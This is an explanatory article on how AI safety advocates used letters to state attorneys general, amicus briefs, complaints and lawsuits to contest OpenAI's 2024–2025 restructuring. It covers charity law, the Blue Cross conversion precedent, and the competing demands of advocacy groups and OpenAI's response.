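# Legal complaints, amicus briefs and appeals to state attorneys general as AI safety advocacy

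## Legal routes open to outsiders, and why OpenAI was exposed to them

AI safety advocates are people and organisations who want to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Much of their work aims at new laws, but since late 2024 some have also asked state officials, regulators and judges to apply existing laws to AI developers. Their main target has been OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, and in December 2024 it proposed to end the charity's control over its business. Advocates wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and filed briefs in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left. Later they complained to regulators and, in 2026, backed lawsuits of their own.

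A state's attorney general is its chief law officer, enforcing consumer protection law and supervising charities. The authority over charities exposed OpenAI to a kind of pressure that its competitors did not face.

### Four routes

A letter to an attorney general is the cheapest route. Anyone may send one, including a competitor. In December 2024, Meta urged California's attorney general to block OpenAI's conversion, as The News International reported. The attorney general alone decides what happens next, and the sender cannot compel an investigation, a meeting or even a reply. But a letter can put facts and legal arguments in front of an official who has powers the sender lacks.

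Most such officials supervise far more than they can investigate. In a brief to the state's highest court, the California Attorney General (2022) said he supervised well over 100,000 organisations and conceded that his office alone could not reasonably investigate every allegation against them. An attorney general may also study a request and turn it down. In April 2025, the California office declined Musk's request to join his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Anna Tong's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025), a Reuters report, the office wrote that Musk had not shown how joining would benefit the public, and that he appeared to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes. The office continued its own review of OpenAI's restructuring.

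An amicus brief, or "friend of the court" brief, lets someone outside a case submit an argument to the judge. The judge may refuse it, or accept it and give it no weight. The filer cannot demand documents, call witnesses or appeal. In December 2024 Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy, asked to file one in Musk's case. Musk wanted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to stop the restructuring until trial. A judge considering such an order weighs the public interest as well as the interests of the two sides, so an outsider's argument could be relevant. Encode (2024) argued that OpenAI's board had made binding commitments to the public and that the restructuring would undermine them. Delaware's attorney general also used an amicus brief to disclose her own review of OpenAI to the same court, according to Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into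 OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025).

A regulatory complaint asks an agency to investigate a suspected breach of a law that the agency enforces. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, polices deceptive business practices. California's attorney general enforces SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, so the same office can receive a letter about a charity and a complaint about a safety framework. The agency need not open a case or reply, and American courts rarely review a decision not to enforce. If the agency does investigate, it can demand documents and testimony, but the complainant has no control over the case and often learns little about it until it ends.

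A lawsuit is the only route that lets an outsider compel others to act. The defendant has to respond, the judge has to rule, and if the case survives its early stages, the plaintiff can obtain internal documents and question witnesses under oath. But lawsuits are expensive, and a plaintiff needs standing, the legal right to bring the claim, which usually depends on a particular injury. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a broad statute against unlawful or unfair business practices, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property, so a general worry about AI, however well founded, is not enough.

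### Who may enforce a charity's purpose

A charity has directors but no owners. It may earn income and pay staff, but nobody may take out a profit. The law binds its assets to the purpose in its founding documents, in return for tax exemption and because donors gave for a stated reason. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Its 2020 certificate of incorporation declares the corporation's property "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes, a passage the presenter Rob Wiblin read out in *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview of November 2025.

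A charity's directors cannot freely move its money to another good use. When a charity changes its function, courts apply a doctrine called cy pres. Governing's *Stinging the Blues* explains that the assets must then serve a purpose as close as possible to the original one.

A charity has no shareholders with a financial reason to sue its directors, and its beneficiaries may be a whole city or, in OpenAI's case, everyone. If all of them could sue, charities might spend their funds on lawyers. State law therefore gives the task of enforcing a charity's legal duties to the attorney general and, in California, to a short list of others. Chief Justice Guerrero (2023), in *Turner v. Victoria*, listed them: the corporation itself, or a member suing in its name; an officer; a director; a person with a contractual, property or reversionary interest in the assets (a reversionary interest is a right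 to get them back); and anyone to whom the attorney general grants "relator" status. An advocacy group with no such tie to the charity is not on the list.

In that case, Debra Turner, a director of a California foundation, sued her fellow directors over a settlement they had approved. They then left her off the board at the next election and argued that she could no longer sue. The court disagreed, because otherwise directors accused of wrongdoing could end a case by removing the person who brought it. Insiders can sue even when the attorney general declines to. In *Holt*, a 1964 case before the California Supreme Court, the attorney general had concluded that changes at an osteopathic college did not warrant legal action and had granted nobody relator status. The court still let a minority of the college's trustees sue the majority, which outsiders could not have done without relator status.

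Relator status allows a member of the public, with permission, to sue in the name of the people of California. The applicant must submit legal arguments, a draft complaint and a sworn statement of facts, and the proposed defendant may answer. The state stays in charge even after granting permission, because the California Attorney General may change the complaint, take over the case or drop it at any stage.

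### Delaware and California

Two attorneys general had authority over OpenAI, on different grounds. Delaware's had it because OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated there. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", as the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) puts it. The directors owe those beneficiaries a duty to pursue the mission. Critics of the restructuring relied on a 1991 Delaware decision, *Oberly v. Kirby*. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees, quotes the decision to argue that directors of a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance it, and that the attorney general is responsible for protecting the charity's beneficiaries.

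California has authority over OpenAI because OpenAI has its headquarters and holds charitable assets there. Under a section reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Government Code*, the attorney general may investigate whether a charity is carrying out the purposes in its articles, and may require people to appear. He may also go to court to secure compliance. Public.Law's *Government Code section 12591* adds that no court may modify or end a charitable trust unless the attorney general is a party, so private litigants cannot rewrite one between themselves.

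It is less clear how far these powers reach into a corporation from another state. American courts usually apply the law of the state of incorporation to a company's internal affairs, and OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware. Some critics argued that this rule did not apply to OpenAI. In a letter to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI (2025) listed the scope of his authority and the choice between California and Delaware law among the points its critics had raised. No court settled the question during the review.

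It may not have mattered much in practice. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024, more than two months before OpenAI published its plan. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, and her office coordinated with Bonta's. Tong reported that OpenAI needed California's approval and had to complete the transition by the end of 2025 to secure a $40 billion funding round. That gave OpenAI good reason to bargain with an official who might sue. Both reviews ended in October 2025 with agreements that let a revised plan go ahead on conditions.

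Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, argued that state attorneys general no longer have the resources or the political will to hold large companies to account, and that leading AI laboratories should have federal charters instead. His objection is about who should hold this power, which the two states held in 2025.

### A worked example: Blue Cross of California

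The earlier conversion of Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer founded in 1937, shows how much the rule on charitable assets can be worth. In August 1992 Blue Cross asked the state's Department of Corporations, which regulated health plans, to let it move its most profitable operations into a for-profit subsidiary called WellPoint and sell about a fifth of the shares to the public. Blue Cross would keep 80 million shares with ten votes each. That left its management with 98% of the votes, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported.

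The department approved the plan in January 1993 and asked for no payment. California law required a nonprofit health insurer that became a for-profit company to give the value of its assets to charity. But Blue Cross had only created a for-profit subsidiary, and the law did not clearly cover that. The consumer group Consumers Union and the California Medical Association objected, legislators introduced a bill, and Blue Cross agreed to pay $100 million. Then Gary Mendoza took over the department in August 1993 and reopened the matter.

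| Date | Step | Terms | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1993 | Department approves the subsidiary | No payment | Nothing |
| Summer 1993 | Blue Cross and legislators reach a deal | $100 million, plus $5 million a year in extra giving | $0.1 billion |
| April 1994 | Mendoza states his demand | At least $100 million that year, plus 40% of Blue Cross's WellPoint shares | $1 billion |
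| Spring 1994 | Blue Cross makes a counter-offer | $125 million and 12 million shares | $0.45 billion |
| September 1994 | Blue Cross offers to convert fully | All its remaining assets | Over $2 billion |
| May 1996 | Conversion takes effect | The 80% stake in WellPoint and further payments | $3 billion to $3.2 billion |

The steps up to 1994 come from the company history *WellPoint Health Networks Inc*. Where the terms included shares, the 1994 values assume a price of $27, close to WellPoint's market price at the time. At that price, Blue Cross's 80 million shares were worth about $2.2 billion, consistent with the figure of more than $2 billion in the Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Foundation Proposal Wins Support* (1994).

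The Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996) put the final sum at about $3 billion, while Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004), a survey by a health advocacy group, put it at over $3.2 billion. Much of the gift was in shares, so its value changed with the share price. By either figure, the public got roughly thirty times what legislators had accepted in 1993. The money endowed two grant-making foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, rather than going to the state treasury or to policyholders. Both foundations still exist, and the California Endowment now reports assets of more than $3 billion.

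Mendoza bargained over control of the foundations as well as their size. In 1995 he objected that the proposed charities would be too close to WellPoint, and he made approval conditional on changes to their board and on their staying out of politics.

The law was only part of the reason he succeeded. In May 1994 the national Blue Cross association began to let for-profit companies hold its main licence, so Blue Cross of California could convert fully without losing its name. Governing also credits the company's political mistakes, which included insulting a leading legislator and irritating the governor. In other states the same principle produced much less. Nevada's regulators let the local plan's assets move to Colorado without valuing them, and the state ended up with $1.5 million for a children's health foundation. Outsiders have sometimes forced a settlement themselves, as in Georgia,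 where nine consumer groups went to court over their insurance commissioner's approval of a conversion and won what Governing puts at $70 million.

The Blue Cross precedent is an imperfect guide to OpenAI. It was driven by a health-plan regulator rather than an attorney general. The remedy was also money, since Blue Cross gave up its stake and the foundations used the proceeds for health care, whereas the advocates who opposed OpenAI's plan argued that no payment could replace the charity's control of the company.

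### OpenAI's structure from 2015 to 2024

For its first years OpenAI was a nonprofit research laboratory with no products or commercial revenue, and it was funded by donations. In the post that set out its restructuring plan, OpenAI (2024) said it had raised $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk. Not for Private Gain gives the total as $130.5 million.

By 2019 OpenAI's leaders estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, far more than donors would give, so they created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. Investors and employees could earn at most a set multiple of what they had put in, and any returns beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The subsidiary raised over $100 million that year and then $1 billion from Microsoft. By late 2024 the nonprofit controlled a for-profit arm, which controlled a holding company, which controlled another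 for-profit company, according to Fortune (2024).

The nonprofit's board had full authority over the entities below it in this structure. The subsidiary's operating agreement, which Frazier quotes, put the duty to the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the structure to the US Senate as a set of safeguards: the nonprofit fully controlled the business, its directors owed their duties to the mission, a majority of them were independent and held no equity, profits were capped, and the nonprofit would govern any AGI. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, an investor, also gave Microsoft no rights to AGI. It was less clear how well the board could use its authority, since Altman returned within days of being dismissed by the board in November 2023.

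The structure also gave attorneys general more power over OpenAI. Tyler Whitmer, a litigator who founded the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, told 80,000 Hours that attorneys general have much more power over charities than over ordinary companies. Because a charity managed all of OpenAI's business, he explained, they had a great deal of power over the business too.

### What the December 2024 proposal would have changed

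On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the financial interests of shareholders, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. The new company would adopt OpenAI's mission as its public benefit and issue ordinary shares. OpenAI said it was making the change mainly because it needed capital, and investors providing such large sums wanted conventional equity.

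The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the existing company for shares in the new one, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and would hire staff to do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said the plan would make the nonprofit one of the best-resourced in history. It would also have made the nonprofit a minority shareholder, with a stake that 80,000 Hours puts at roughly 10% to 20%.

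The change in legal duties was at least as large as the change in ownership. Under the old structure, the people in charge of OpenAI's technology had to put the mission first, and an attorney general could go to court if they did not. Under the proposal, the people in charge would have had to weigh the mission against shareholders' returns. Not for Private Gain pointed out that only shareholders could then have sued over how the directors weighed the two, and shareholders mostly have reason to want more profit. The attorneys general would still have supervised the nonprofit, but its role would have been reduced to giving grants and owning some stock.

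OpenAI did not say in its proposal whether the cap on profits would survive or who would own AGI. It also did not say whether the new company would keep a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first.

### Developers that were never charities

Google and Meta have always been ordinary companies, and Anthropic has been a PBC since its founding. None of them holds its business on a charitable trust, so an attorney general has no charitable purpose to enforce against them and no conversion to review. A mission statement does not create that authority. If Anthropic's directors gave too little weight to its stated public benefit, only its shareholders could sue over it.

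Other laws do apply to these companies. A false public claim about safety may count as deception under consumer protection law, and SB 53 requires large developers, whatever their corporate form, to publish a safety framework and follow it. But these laws cover particular statements and practices, and don't give officials a say in who controls the company or the power to make its directors put humanity's interests ahead of its investors'.

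## The advocates' case for stopping OpenAI's restructuring

On 9 April 2025 a coalition of California charities, foundations and unions petitioned Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to make sure that the public received full value for the assets of OpenAI's charity. Eight days later a group of AI safety advocates, law professors and former OpenAI employees wrote to Bonta and Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, arguing that the charity should keep control of OpenAI no matter how much anyone offered for it. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had been writing to Bonta since January 2024 and wanted him to dissolve the charity.

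### Who signed the letter of 17 April

The 17 April letter, Not for Private Gain, became public six days later. Its first signatory was Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy and ethics in 2017 and 2018. Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2025) introduced him as a co-author in *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI’s Latest Corporate Governance Pivot*. The next three signatories were Sunny Gandhi and Nathan Calvin of Encode and Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that does legal advocacy on the safety of new technology. Whitmer and his LASST colleague Vivian Dong were two of the five people who signed a follow-up letter in May.

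Thirty-five people and two organisations signed in April. Three are Nobel laureates: the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Ten are former OpenAI employees, though press counts varied. The Associated Press counted Hedley and nine others, which matches the signature list. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counted nine, apparently leaving out Hedley. SiliconANGLE's *Former OpenAI staff and AI experts ask Attorneys General* (2025) counted eleven, including four anonymous current employees, and named several researchers who had not signed. Those details fit a June 2024 open letter about AI workers' right to warn the public, so the site probably confused the two letters.

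### A purpose about how AGI turns out

The charity's purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and the signers treated building AGI as only one means to that end. OpenAI's leaders had often described the purpose this way. Greg Brockman, its president, said in 2019 that the goal was for AGI to go well for the world, whoever built it. In its charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI also says it will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others achieve this outcome.

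The distinction matters because OpenAI defended the restructuring mainly by saying it needed to compete. Anything that helped it raise money and hire staff would serve the purpose of building AGI. But if its purpose is for AGI to benefit everyone, OpenAI also has to show that humanity is better off with OpenAI in the lead. The signers doubted that it could, citing reports that it had cut back safety testing and broken a promise to give 20% of its computing power to a safety team.

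The wording of OpenAI's articles supports the advocates on this point, because courts in Delaware and California read a charity's articles much as they read a contract, and the word "ensure" describes a result. Jennings's office used similar language in its announcement in Delaware News (2025), which describes the mission as including the safe development and distribution of AGI.

But the wording leaves open how the charity should pursue its purpose. The 2020 certificate of incorporation, quoted in the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), lets the charity conduct or fund AI research and support related "educational, economic, and safety policy research and initiatives". The passage doesn't require the charity to control a company, so a defender of the plan could argue that a rich grant-making foundation would fit it too. The original purpose clause of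 2015 supported the signers' case even less, since it was mostly about funding research and technology. The signers accepted in a footnote that a commercial company might, in principle, build AGI responsibly, but they argued that OpenAI had committed itself to a higher standard and had benefited from doing so.

### Control as a charitable asset

The charity had a small share of OpenAI's profits at the time, but it fully controlled the company. The signers regarded this control as the charity's most important asset because it let the charity's directors decide how OpenAI would develop and release AGI.

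The signers based their legal argument on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware decision. The court wrote that an action posing a "palpable and identifiable threat" to a charity's goals would be *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the corporation's legal powers. The signers also cited the decision to argue that approval by directors with no personal stake does not make such a transaction binding. Under their argument, OpenAI's board could not lawfully give up control even if it sincerely thought the deal was good.

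The main evidence against this premise is that Altman quickly returned after the board dismissed him in November 2023, and several directors lost their seats as a result. The charity's control failed the first time the board used it, so it may not be worth much. The signers replied that the existing structure still contained a legal duty, and that officials could and should enforce it when it was breached. That is a good reason to keep the duty, but the charity's control had done little for safety without such enforcement, and neither attorney general had yet gone to court to enforce it.

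### Whether any price could replace control

The signers pointed out that the December 2024 proposal assigned no value to the charity's control, so the charity might have received nothing for giving it up. OpenAI could have met that objection by paying more, but the signers also argued that no payment would be enough, because the charity could not buy the same influence over AGI with the money.

The signers quoted *Holt* for the rule that a charity cannot spend its contributions on a different good cause. Grants for health care, education and science might do a great deal of good without making AGI safer. They compared the plan to a nonprofit devoted to safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 and spending the proceeds on other causes.

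The closest precedent the advocates found was in Pennsylvania, where the attorney general sued in 2002 to stop the charitable trust that controlled Hershey Foods from selling its stake. The court found that even a premium for control would not be adequate compensation. That trust existed to support a school, so running a chocolate company was at most indirectly connected to its purpose, whereas OpenAI's charity would have given up control of the very technology its purpose concerns. Still, a Pennsylvania ruling does not bind courts in Delaware or California, and California had accepted about $3 billion when Blue Cross gave up its charitable status.

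The signers accepted that money could in principle buy some influence over AGI, but thought it could no longer buy as much as the charity already had. Much of the argument depends on this judgement, which they did not defend in detail. A foundation with $30 billion could fund a large amount of safety research, and if OpenAI fell behind for lack of capital, the charity would control a less important company. But a board that controls the company can stop the release of a dangerous model, which a grant-making foundation has no power to do.

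The signers also questioned whether OpenAI had to end the charity's control to raise capital. The company had told a court that investors disliked its unfamiliar profit caps and wanted a simpler capital structure, but it had not explained why removing the caps also required ending that control. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI announced a plan that dropped the caps and kept some form of nonprofit control.

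### Whether the attorneys general had to refuse

The signers therefore concluded that Bonta and Jennings had "both the authority and duty" to protect the charity's purpose, and urged them to halt the restructuring. Bonta's office had already claimed some of that authority. The Markup (2025) reported that in December 2024 the office wrote to OpenAI that the charity's assets were permanently dedicated to its purpose, and asked how OpenAI planned to transfer them.

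The duty to refuse is harder to establish. Attorneys general have wide discretion over which cases to bring, and *Holt* arose after an attorney general had decided not to act. An official could also agree that control matters and approve a restructuring with conditions to protect it. Officials would have to refuse only if no realistic conditions could protect control, and the letter does not show that. The signers left some room for compromise by asking the officials not to let the restructuring proceed "as planned".

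The advocates had a stronger argument about timing. The attorneys general would have lost most of their power over OpenAI's business once the charity lost control, so they had reason to settle the terms before approving any restructuring.

### The safeguards at stake and the remedies

The signers listed six safeguards in OpenAI's existing structure, most of which Altman had described to Congress in 2023. Their May letter updated the list after OpenAI changed its plan.

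| Safeguard | Existing structure | December 2024 proposal | Plan of 5 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | Yes | No | No by default |
| Leaders owe a duty to the purpose, which attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No | No by default |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the rest goes to the nonprofit | Yes | No, according to press reports | No |
| A majority of directors are independent | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
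| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No by default | No by default |
| OpenAI will stop competing with, and assist, a safety-conscious project close to AGI | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

Only the losses in the top two rows followed directly from OpenAI's December announcement. For the others, the signers had to rely on press reports and default rules, or note that OpenAI had not said what would happen.

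The signers asked the attorneys general to put thirteen questions to OpenAI. Several concerned the board's reasoning, including what alternatives it had considered and what had changed since Altman praised the old safeguards in 2023. Others asked which directors had a personal interest in the deal, who would own AGI, and who could act if the new company did something clearly harmful to humanity. The signers also wanted OpenAI's internal estimates of the profits above the caps. Without those estimates, outsiders could not tell how much the charity was giving up.

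The signers wanted the officials to block the plan and preserve all six safeguards. They wanted the attorneys general, directors and parties with a special interest in the matter to be able to enforce the duty to put the mission first. They also accepted that the safeguards had not stopped management from trying to remove them, so they asked for changes to the charity's board. They wanted the attorneys general to remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the restructuring decision, and they wanted most of the remaining directors to have no financial interest in the business. To supervise a company with thousands of employees, the board would need its own staff, budget and expertise, and regular information from management.

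### Why "control" could still mean little

On 5 May OpenAI said that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told employees the decision followed discussions with civic leaders and the offices of the two attorneys general. How much the advocates' letters contributed is disputed. The business would still become a PBC, with the nonprofit as a large shareholder.

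A week later Hedley, Whitmer, Dong and Calvin sent the attorneys general a follow-up, together with Michael Dorff, a UCLA law professor who has written a book on public benefit corporations. Not for Private Gain now called the change a possible step in the right direction. OpenAI had published few details, so the five worked out what the plan would mean under Delaware's default rules, which apply unless a company's documents set different ones. They assumed the nonprofit would have enough votes to choose the new company's directors.

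Even with those votes, the nonprofit could not have made the directors put the mission first. By default, directors of a public benefit corporation have a duty to balance profit and public benefit, whether a charity or investors elected them.

Suppose OpenAI had a new model ready and its safety staff wanted three more months of testing, which would cost several billion dollars. The old operating agreement put the mission first. The directors of a public benefit corporation could instead weigh the cost to shareholders against the risk and release the model. The nonprofit might then dismiss them, but their replacements would have to balance the same interests and could reach the same decision.

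Voting power is also weaker than the power to manage a company. Shareholders elect directors, can sometimes remove them, and vote on fundamental transactions, but they do not run the business day to day. The authors quoted a 2005 decision in which the Delaware Supreme Court said that a majority of the votes does not by itself put a shareholder in active control. The old structure had given the charity full management control. In early May, according to press reports the authors cited, OpenAI had not yet settled whether the nonprofit would be able to dismiss the new company's directors.

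Weakening the nonprofit would also have weakened the attorneys general's oversight, because they could hold the charity's board to its duties only in decisions that the board had the power to make. Shareholders were unlikely to provide that oversight instead. The authors knew of no reported case in which a shareholder had held a public benefit corporation to its public benefit, although Delaware had allowed such companies for more than a decade.

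The authors asked the attorneys general to require a new clause in the PBC's certificate of incorporation. It would state that directors and officers owed their primary duty to the mission and the charter, with all other interests subordinate, in terms at least as strong as those of the old operating agreement. They also wanted a way to enforce that duty, and offered OpenAI a choice:

- OpenAI could give the nonprofit, by contract, at least the powers it had under the operating agreement, including the power to dismiss the PBC's directors and executives. The contract would have to protect those powers from later amendment or dilution.
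- Alternatively, the certificate could set up another system of enforcement, at least as independent and robust as supervision by the attorneys general.

Delaware law gives companies broad freedom to put such terms in their certificates of incorporation, so the demands were legally feasible. But the old operating agreement was not public, so the advocates could not list the powers they wanted to preserve.

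The follow-up also shows that the advocates cared most about OpenAI's legal duty to its mission. They set aside the profit caps and the ownership of AGI, though they warned that losing these could transfer extraordinary wealth and power from the public to investors. In April they had asked the officials to stop the restructuring, but by May they were proposing terms on which it could go ahead.

### The coalition of California charities

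The coalition EyesOnOpenAI submitted the petition of 9 April. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) counted about 60 members, led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, a civic organisation. It described the petition as a formal step that would oblige Bonta to respond, although he could reject it. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the coalition of serious misconceptions.

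The coalition took as its model the health insurance conversions of the 1990s, which had created some of its own members. These included the California Endowment and the California Wellness Foundation, whose money came from the conversion of the insurer HealthNet, according to the Economic Security Project's *Over 50 Organizations Call on CA AG Rob Bonta* (2025).

The San Francisco Foundation and its fellow petitioners wanted Bonta to sue OpenAI and halt the restructuring until he had established the full value of the charity's assets and had them transferred to one or more nonprofits with independent boards. Fred Blackwell, the foundation's chief executive, said the coalition did not oppose a conversion in itself, according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*.

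The petitioners also argued that OpenAI had been breaking the law for years. In 2020 it had removed a commitment to open-source technology from its purpose clause, which they called an illegal diversion of assets that donors had given for the earlier purpose. They also objected to how profits would be divided. By their account, Microsoft would receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its $13 billion investment, then 49% up to a cap of about $92 billion, while the charity received 2%.

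The coalition valued the assets at up to $300 billion, the reported value of the whole company. Investors and employees also had claims on that value, so $300 billion was the most the charity could expect. The petitioners also cited a $97.4 billion offer for the charity's assets from a group led by Musk, which was a better guide to the minimum.

The petitioners raised safety mostly as evidence that the charity had failed in its mission. They said OpenAI had closed its team for long-term AI risks within a year of announcing it, and cited a warning from current and former employees about human extinction. But the remedies they wanted concerned the charity's assets and who should hold them.

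The coalition met Bonta in May and then wrote to him again, Nonprofit Quarterly reported. In 2026, after the October 2025 agreements, it asked him to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chip company Cerebras for alleged self-dealing by OpenAI's leaders, according to Lia Russell of The Sacramento Bee. It also called on him to revisit his agreement with OpenAI as the company prepared to sell shares to the public, the Economic Security Project announced.

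### Public Citizen's letters

Public Citizen had started more than a year earlier, before OpenAI published any plan to restructure. Its president, Robert Weissman, sent Bonta the first letter on 9 January 2024. In *Letter to California Attorney General on OpenAI’s Nonprofit Status*, he argued that Altman's return had shown the business controlling the charity, when the law required the opposite. He wrote that if an investigation confirmed this, Bonta should seek to dissolve the charity and use the value of its assets to endow foundations for AI ethics and safety.

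Weissman also set out how to value those assets. He said the charity should receive a control premium, the extra amount a buyer pays for the power to run a company. It should be larger than usual, in his view, because the buyers would also be free to run OpenAI for profit, which the operating agreement did not allow. He would then add the value of the charity's right to all profits above the caps.

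Four more letters followed during 2024. By December Public Citizen was asking for well over $30 billion and insisting that none of it go to OpenAI's own charity. Public Citizen's *OpenAI’s For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise* gave two main reasons. First, Altman sat on the charity's board and ran the business, so he would be on both sides of any negotiation over the price. Second, Public Citizen did not trust the existing board to use a large stake in OpenAI for the public. OpenAI was short of cash and would probably pay in shares. At the valuation of the time, $30 billion would have been about a fifth of the company, probably enough to make the charity its largest shareholder.

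In September 2025, when OpenAI proposed to give the nonprofit a stake worth $100 billion, Public Citizen urged both attorneys general to reject the plan. OpenAI's valuation had risen from $86 billion to an estimated $500 billion in less than two years, and Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* attributed much of the rise to the expected end of the profit caps. On that view, OpenAI owed the nonprofit at least the difference between its current value and its value with the caps in place. This is a sensible way to put a minimum price on the caps, but Public Citizen did not estimate OpenAI's value with the caps in place, and growth in revenue and users would also explain part of the rise.

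### Where the demands agreed and conflicted

All these critics held that OpenAI's assets were bound to its charitable purpose and that the attorneys general should act before the restructuring took effect. None of them trusted the charity's current board. The two camps seem to have been on friendly terms. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), published that November, thanked the EyesOnOpenAI coalition for its work.

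Their remedies were harder to combine. If the charity kept control, as Hedley and his co-signers wanted, Bonta would have no sale of control to price, and the assets would stay with OpenAI's own nonprofit. If OpenAI instead bought its independence at a fair price, new foundations might receive $100 billion or more, but a company that no charity controlled would be developing AGI, which is the outcome Hedley's group had written its letter to prevent.

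The conflict became public on 5 May, when Hedley's group found the promise of continued nonprofit control encouraging and asked for stronger terms. Public Citizen rejected the promise the same day. Weissman said the nonprofit had done nothing discernible to restrain the business and gave no reason to expect better. He wanted the nonprofit dissolved and the business made independent after paying fair value, which he now put at close to $100 billion.

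As a compromise, Bonta could have had both control and the shares transferred to a new, independent charity, if control is itself a charitable asset, as Hedley's group argued. The coalition's petition was compatible with this, and by September 2025 Public Citizen was similarly asking for the controlling interest to go to independent charities. Weissman had earlier doubted that even a committed board could restore the charity's authority, pointing out in *Follow Up Letter to California Attorney General on OpenAI’s Nonprofit Status* in March 2024 that any new directors would know what had happened to their predecessors, and that OpenAI's staff had threatened to leave for Microsoft.

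## OpenAI's answer to its critics

OpenAI's leaders denied that they were abandoning the charity's purpose. They argued that the purpose required far more money than the old structure could attract, and that if OpenAI fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would control AGI instead. They made this case publicly in December 2024, and their lawyers repeated it in a 13-page letter to California's attorney general dated 15 May 2025. In August 2025, OpenAI also used its litigation with Musk to demand documents from nonprofits that had opposed the restructuring.

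### The need for capital

In its December post, OpenAI pointed to the hundreds of billions of dollars that large companies were putting into AI. In May, its lawyers told Bonta that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year and Google $75 billion, and that Musk's company xAI had raised more than $12 billion. Training GPT-3, released in 2020, had taken over 17,000 times as much computing power as training GPT-1 two years earlier. According to OpenAI, many potential investors had turned down its recent funding rounds because it could not offer them ordinary shares. Those who did invest had made their money conditional on a change of structure.

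Obsolete, the newsletter that first published the letter, questioned the claim about reluctant investors. Its article *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* pointed out that Bloomberg had described OpenAI's October 2024 round as oversubscribed. Both accounts could be true, since a round can attract more money than it needs even if some investors stay away. The investors' conditions are easier to confirm. SoftBank, the Japanese conglomerate, could take back $10 billion of a $30 billion investment if the restructuring did not go forward.

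But SoftBank does not seem to have needed the nonprofit to lose control. After OpenAI promised in May to keep the nonprofit in charge, SoftBank's finance chief said that "nothing has really changed" for SoftBank. Two months after the restructuring closed, SoftBank finalised a $41 billion investment, according to The Fletcher School. The critics suspected that investors were content because the nonprofit's remaining control was too weak to trouble them.

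### A richer nonprofit and a familiar kind of company

OpenAI also argued that the nonprofit could do more good with money. It said in December that the old structure made it hard for the nonprofit to do more than control the business. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, later argued that the nonprofit's stake would grow with the company and pay for more philanthropy.

The nonprofit's 26% stake made it the largest nonprofit in the United States, with assets of about $130 billion on paper, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). OpenAI made $7.5 million in grants in 2024, and in December 2025 the foundation announced $40.5 million for more than 200 nonprofits. The foundation has also pledged $25 billion for health and for protecting society against AI risks, but by January 2026 it had given no timetable.

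Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, called the OpenAI Foundation's first grants embarrassingly small. Most large American foundations must pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which for the OpenAI Foundation would be roughly $6.5 billion, but the rule does not apply to it because it is legally a public charity. In its defence, most of its wealth is in shares of one company, which it would have to sell before it could spend the money. Larger grants would not have addressed the concerns of advocates who wanted the charity to keep control.

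Third, OpenAI argued that the public benefit corporation is an established form that rivals such as Anthropic already use. That is true, but Anthropic never had a charity whose authority the new form would replace. The comparison also understated how unusual OpenAI was. In July 2026, a commentary in Fortune (2026) warned investors that a charity controlled OpenAI's board, unlike the boards of Microsoft, Google and Anthropic.

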